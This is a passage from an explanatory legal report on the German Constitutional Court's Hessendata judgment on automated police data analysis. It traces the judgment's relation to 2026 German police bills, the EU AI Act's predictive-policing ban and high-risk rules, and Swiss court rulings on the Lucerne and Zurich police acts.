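The Bundestag passed that reform on 13 November 2026 by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions (Bundestag, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026). It is meant to strengthen the foreign and domestic intelligence services and to carry out requirements of the Constitutional Court. The Court has ruled several times on the services themselves, so these requirements may come from those rulings rather than from the Hessendata judgment.

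### The federal bills in parliament

Supporters and opponents took the same sides as before, even before the police bills reached parliament. In April 2026 the BDK, the detectives' union, welcomed the justice ministry's draft on criminal procedure as a response to crimes that offenders now plan and commit digitally. GFF called the same draft largely unconstitutional and advised against introducing the powers at all. It also saw many serious problems with the interior ministry's drafts under both the constitution and EU law.

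The Bundestag first debated the proposals on 8 July, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026) for the interior committee shows that the governing CDU/CSU and SPD moved for a single expert hearing on all three bills. The hearing took place on 21 September.

Eight experts testified. Köver's *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026), published by the digital rights outlet netzpolitik.org, reports that nearly all of them wanted changes, except those from the police, and that some wanted the new powers deleted. The Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) describes a similar range of views, from approval, sometimes with requests for improvements, to complete rejection.

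Martina Link, vice-president of the BKA, called the powers up to date and praised the wording for not tying them to a particular technology. Alexander Poitz, deputy chairman of the police union GdP, stressed that police could retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason and under set conditions. Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines automated decision-making, thought the plans violated the Basic Law and EU law. Much of her criticism concerned the facial search. She argued that the deletion rules would have no effect in practice because the search requires a database of faces. She also argued that people might withdraw from public life for fear of attracting police attention.

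In 2024 Markus Löffelmann proposed a way for parliaments to grade police data and make automated analysis lawful. Two years later he told the committee that the rules on data analysis still needed "groundwork", and that such analysis was probably the most powerful instrument the legislature had had to decide on in 25 years. His criticism weighs more heavily against the bill than a call for a ban would, because he has tried to make such a law work. The open wording that Link praised points to the same weakness, since the Court expects lawmakers to describe the method of analysis if they want it to count as limited.

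n-tv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026) reports that four days after the hearing the Bundestag passed a separate law, a new Federal Police Act, at the second attempt. On 20 October the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers to analyse data as planned.

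## The judgment's place in the AI Act debate and in other European countries

Sebastian Golla, who wrote the Hamburg complaint, predicted that the 2023 judgment would matter beyond Germany. A citation by a foreign court or parliament, or a campaign that argues from the judgment, would be good evidence for this. A foreign rule that resembles the Court's standard is weaker evidence, because its drafters may have got the idea elsewhere. The judgment has been cited in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. The EU's AI Act reflects some of the Court's concerns, but its history gives little reason to think that its drafters took them from the judgment.

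### Which came first

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others that it classes as "high-risk". EU lawmakers were still negotiating it when the Court ruled.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| April 2022 | The European Parliament's two lead negotiators propose adding a ban on predictive policing |
| 16 February 2023 | The Federal Constitutional Court gives its judgment |
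| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position, including a ban |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the Act |

The judgment may have influenced Parliament, which settled its position four months later, but the idea of a ban on predictive policing was older. Two campaign organisations, Fair Trials and European Digital Rights (EDRi), led a joint call for one in March 2022, almost a year before the Court ruled. Parliament's 2023 version covered predictions about groups as well as individuals, whether or not they were based solely on profiling. Negotiations with the member states' governments then narrowed the text, so little of any influence the judgment had on Parliament's position survived.

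The AI Act does not cite the judgment, though EU regulations seldom cite national courts. Even a summary of the judgment written for followers of AI regulation, *German Federal Constitutional Court's Decision on Automated Predictive Policing Algorithms*, did not mention the Act, though it did mention a report on biased algorithms by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency.

### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

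Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit an offence, if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone automatically from their personal data. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which the state should judge people by what they have actually done. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

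Article 5 of the AI Act would forbid the Hessian police from adding a function to Hessendata that used only age, address and earlier contacts with the police to rate how likely each person in their case files was to commit a burglary. The ban does not cover the search in which Hesse's officers linked several cash machine explosions through one car, because that search started from crimes that had already happened.

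Kristin Pfeffer, who teaches law at Hamburg's police academy, wrote *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Niedersächsischen Polizei- und Ordnungsbehördengesetzes* (2026) for Lower Saxony's parliament. She reaches the same result for the Land's planned power to analyse police data, because she reads the ban as covering only predictions that rest exclusively on personal profiling, which the bill does not aim at.

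The AI Act is stricter than the Court on machine ratings of individuals. The judges considered such ratings especially intrusive but did not rule them out in every case, whereas Article 5 forbids a rating based solely on profiling even when lives are at stake. The word "solely" makes the ban easy to avoid, however, because a system that also uses facts about an actual offence may no longer fall under it. The Court's conditions would still apply to that system.

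### Why Hessendata would usually be high-risk

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Hesse assured the Court that Hessendata used no AI. If that is still true, and the software only finds matches by rules that people wrote, the Act may not apply to it. The Court's standard would still apply, because it covers automated data analysis of any kind.

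If the software counts as AI, whether it is high-risk depends on its purpose. The relevant police uses listed in Annex III of the Act include assessing the risk that someone will become a victim of crime, assessing the risk that someone will offend when the assessment does not rest solely on profiling, and profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime. German law distinguishes between preventing danger and prosecuting offences, but the Act's term "law enforcement" covers both.

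Pfeffer argues that automated data analysis by police touches on at least the last two of these uses, and that an assessment of who might become a victim will often follow. She therefore considers AI systems used for such analysis to be high-risk as a rule. According to the abstract of Pfeffer (2026), she repeated this view in September in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* and added that the constitutional limits are still open in many respects. The qualifier "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions, such as a program that only sorts seized photographs by date, which would be hard to fit into any of these uses.

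The classification imposes duties on both the provider and the deployer of a system. The provider, normally the company that developed the system, must manage its risks throughout its life, ensure the quality of training and test data, document how it works, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The deployer, here the police, must assign that oversight to competent people, check that the input data are relevant, monitor the system and assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. Both must register the system, but the public cannot see the entries for police systems.

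Under the AI Act, Hesse may have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. An authority that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market takes over the provider's duties, and Pfeffer gives the name "hessen-DATA" as an example. The police would then have to check whether Palantir had met the requirements and meet them themselves in future. That could be difficult, since they bought the software because they could not build their own.

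As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. In February 2026 Pfeffer could not yet predict whether or when this change would come. Critics she cites call the proposed treatment of existing systems an "amnesty" that would let companies flood the market with abusive technology before the rules took full effect. The more important date for Hessendata is 2 August 2030, the deadline under a transitional rule for public authorities to bring systems they already use into compliance, unless a significant design change triggers the duties sooner.

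### What the Act leaves to national constitutions

The AI Act's high-risk rules are largely product safety law, covering how well a system works and who supervises it. The Court considered whether the police have good enough grounds to search the data in the first place. Hesse could test its software thoroughly, log every query, train every officer and comply fully with the Act, but its law would still be unconstitutional if it let officers run an unrestricted analysis, including of witnesses' files, without an identifiable danger.

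The Act is more useful on the safeguards for self-learning systems, which the judges left unspecified. A Land can take some of that detail from the Act's rules on data quality, documentation and risk management. But the Act does not set a threshold for interference or determine which databases the software may search.

Pfeffer concludes that the Basic Law remains the test for German police powers to use high-risk systems, because the Act only partly harmonises this field. Member states may set stricter conditions for use but may not change the Act's technical and organisational requirements. EU law is fully harmonised for the practices that Article 5 prohibits, so the Constitutional Court would have to apply the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to them instead of the Basic Law. The judgment therefore keeps most of its force in Germany, but the Act does not extend the judgment's threshold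 to other member states.

Pfeffer also applies the Court's point about the limits of manual work to the forecasts of danger on which police powers depend. Software can now condense whole databases into a suspicion almost instantly. Parliament has not changed the legal threshold, she argues, but technology undermines it. Human oversight, which the Act requires, only partly addresses this problem. An officer may check a result carefully and find every link in it correct, even though nobody would have formed the suspicion without the software.

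The Act also exempts national security, whereas the Court's standard has no such exemption for police powers. The CJEU counts preventing terrorism as part of national security, but treats fighting serious crime as a matter of internal security. Pfeffer infers that the Act does not govern the parts of Lower Saxony's bill directed at terrorist offences and threats to the state. On this reading, the Act would apply to a platform when police used it to look for burglars, but not when they used it to look for terrorists. The inference is open to doubt, because the exemption covers systems only in so far as authorities use them "exclusively" for military, defence or security purposes, and police use these platforms for many other purposes.

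German limits might affect analysis outside Germany through Europol, the EU's police agency. Since 2022, national police have been able to ask Europol to analyse data for them, provided their own law would allow the analysis. Pfeffer calls this condition a "lawfulness filter". If the filter works as intended, German police could not avoid the Court's conditions by sending their data to Europol in The Hague. This conclusion is inferred from the rules and does not show whether Europol or any other country has adopted the Court's reasoning.

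### The Swiss ruling on Lucerne

Switzerland's highest court, the Bundesgericht in Lausanne, cited the judgment twice in *1C_63/2023* (2024), its ruling of 17 October 2024 on the police act of the canton of Lucerne. Fifteen residents had challenged five new provisions of the act on 1 February 2023, two weeks before the German judgment, so their complaint could not have drawn on it. The text published by Grüne Luzern (2023) relies instead on a Swiss ruling of November 2022 against similar rules in the canton of Solothurn.

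The Bundesgericht struck down two provisions. One let cameras record passing vehicles and their occupants, compare them with databases and build movement profiles. The other let Lucerne join a network through which police and other authorities across Switzerland could retrieve almost any police data. The judges did not cite the 2023 judgment to support either result. They based the camera ruling mainly on their own earlier decisions and on the division of powers between the cantons and the federation, and cited a 2018 German constitutional decision on a related point.

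The 2023 judgment was relevant to a third provision, which allowed "analysis systems" for crimes that the same offenders commit repeatedly. Lucerne mainly intended it for two databases, PICAR for property crime and PICSEL for cybercrime. With PICAR, staff export possible serial offences to a spreadsheet each day, and an analyst enters them case by case. The Bundesgericht did not consider this a significantly deeper intrusion than ordinary police work. But the statute did not define an analysis system, so it could also cover "intelligent" software that uses algorithms to evaluate large amounts of data. Like the German judges, the Bundesgericht considered what the wording would permit as well as what the police were doing.

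The Swiss Bundesgericht first cited the German judgment for the point that people can hardly trace or control how complex algorithmic systems reach their results, so errors go unnoticed or uncorrected. It cited the judgment again on a limit in Lucerne's law, which allowed the software to use only data from police and customs authorities. The Bundesgericht found this limit insufficient because police data also cover victims, informants and people who report crimes, and officers may have obtained some of the data through especially intrusive measures. It noted that the German court had taken the same view.

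The Bundesgericht drew partly on these passages when it concluded that the provision could not support serious interferences with fundamental rights. It also found the provision too broad for such purposes because it covered minor offences, including shoplifting. It still let the provision stand, because Swiss judges annul a cantonal rule only if no reasonable interpretation can reconcile it with higher law. Under the court's interpretation, Lucerne may use simple systems in which staff enter the data by hand and human analysts examine it. The software may search for terms and matches, such as an email address that appears in several fraud cases, but may not derive predictions or recommendations by itself.

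The judges used the AI Act's definition of AI for that last distinction. They also cited the Act's rules on facial recognition, so the ruling combines the German judgment with EU legislation that does not bind Switzerland. Its reliance on manual entry resembles the German court's suggestion that officers could add files by hand, but the Bundesgericht cited no source for this. It also did not adopt the German court's requirement of an identifiable danger. The Bundesgericht demonstrably shared the German court's view of the risks, but it devised its own solution.

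### From Lucerne to Zurich

The ruling soon affected legislation elsewhere in Switzerland. In March 2025 the government of the canton of Zurich proposed changes to its police act, which it said it had adapted to the Lucerne decision. The cantonal parliament passed them on 30 March 2026. Six organisations and six individuals challenged them in August, in a complaint by the lawyer Viktor Györffy. The organisations include Zurich's Democratic Jurists, the local Chaos Computer Club, the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft and the canton's Social Democrats.

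According to Györffy's *Beschwerde* (2026), the new act distinguishes simple systems, which carry out rules set by people, from intelligent ones, which derive results independently. Police may use simple systems for any of their tasks. They may process sensitive data with intelligent systems only if there are serious signs of a felony, a serious misdemeanour or a danger to someone's life. Specially trained staff must operate these systems and check the results, and the police must keep a log.

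Györffy disputes that this follows the Lucerne ruling. The Bundesgericht had accepted simple systems because manual entry kept the amount of data manageable, whereas Zurich expressly permits the automated analysis of large datasets. A program can follow fixed rules and still build a profile, as credit scoring has done for years. Zurich's definition of a simple system also resembles the wording that excludes ordinary software from the term AI in the AI Act's preamble. That wording helps to decide whether the AI Act applies, but it was never meant to show that software intrudes little on people's rights, and it would not show this under the German court's scale, which also counts the type and amount of data.

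The campaign's court complaint cites the 2023 judgment twice, both times through the Lucerne ruling, to argue that data are not harmless just because they come from the police. The campaign uses this argument against the intelligent systems in general and against a power to compare images with other police databases. The Zurich government's link to the judgment is even weaker. The government adapted its bill to a Swiss decision that cites the German one, and its account of the changes refers to the Bundesgericht's case law.

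### Reasons to doubt a wide influence

The judgment rests on German constitutional law, so no other country has to follow it. In the operative part, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2023), the Court assesses the Hamburg provision against two articles of the Basic Law, from which it derives the right to informational self-determination.

The judgment can also influence Swiss courts more easily than most other foreign courts. The Bundesgericht writes many of its rulings in German, protects informational self-determination under the Swiss constitution and already consults German decisions on policing, as its use of the 2018 decision shows. Its citations are therefore weak evidence of what judges in France or Denmark would do.

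A Dutch or French judge who needs authority on the dangers of opaque software can cite the CJEU's June 2022 ruling on air passenger data instead of the German judgment. The CJEU ruling binds courts throughout the EU, and the German court itself drew on it.

But the CJEU did not have to decide in that case what happens when police join their own case files, phone records and intelligence in one system. The German judgment contains a detailed scale for that question, and the Bundesgericht turned to the judgment on both the breadth of police data and opacity.
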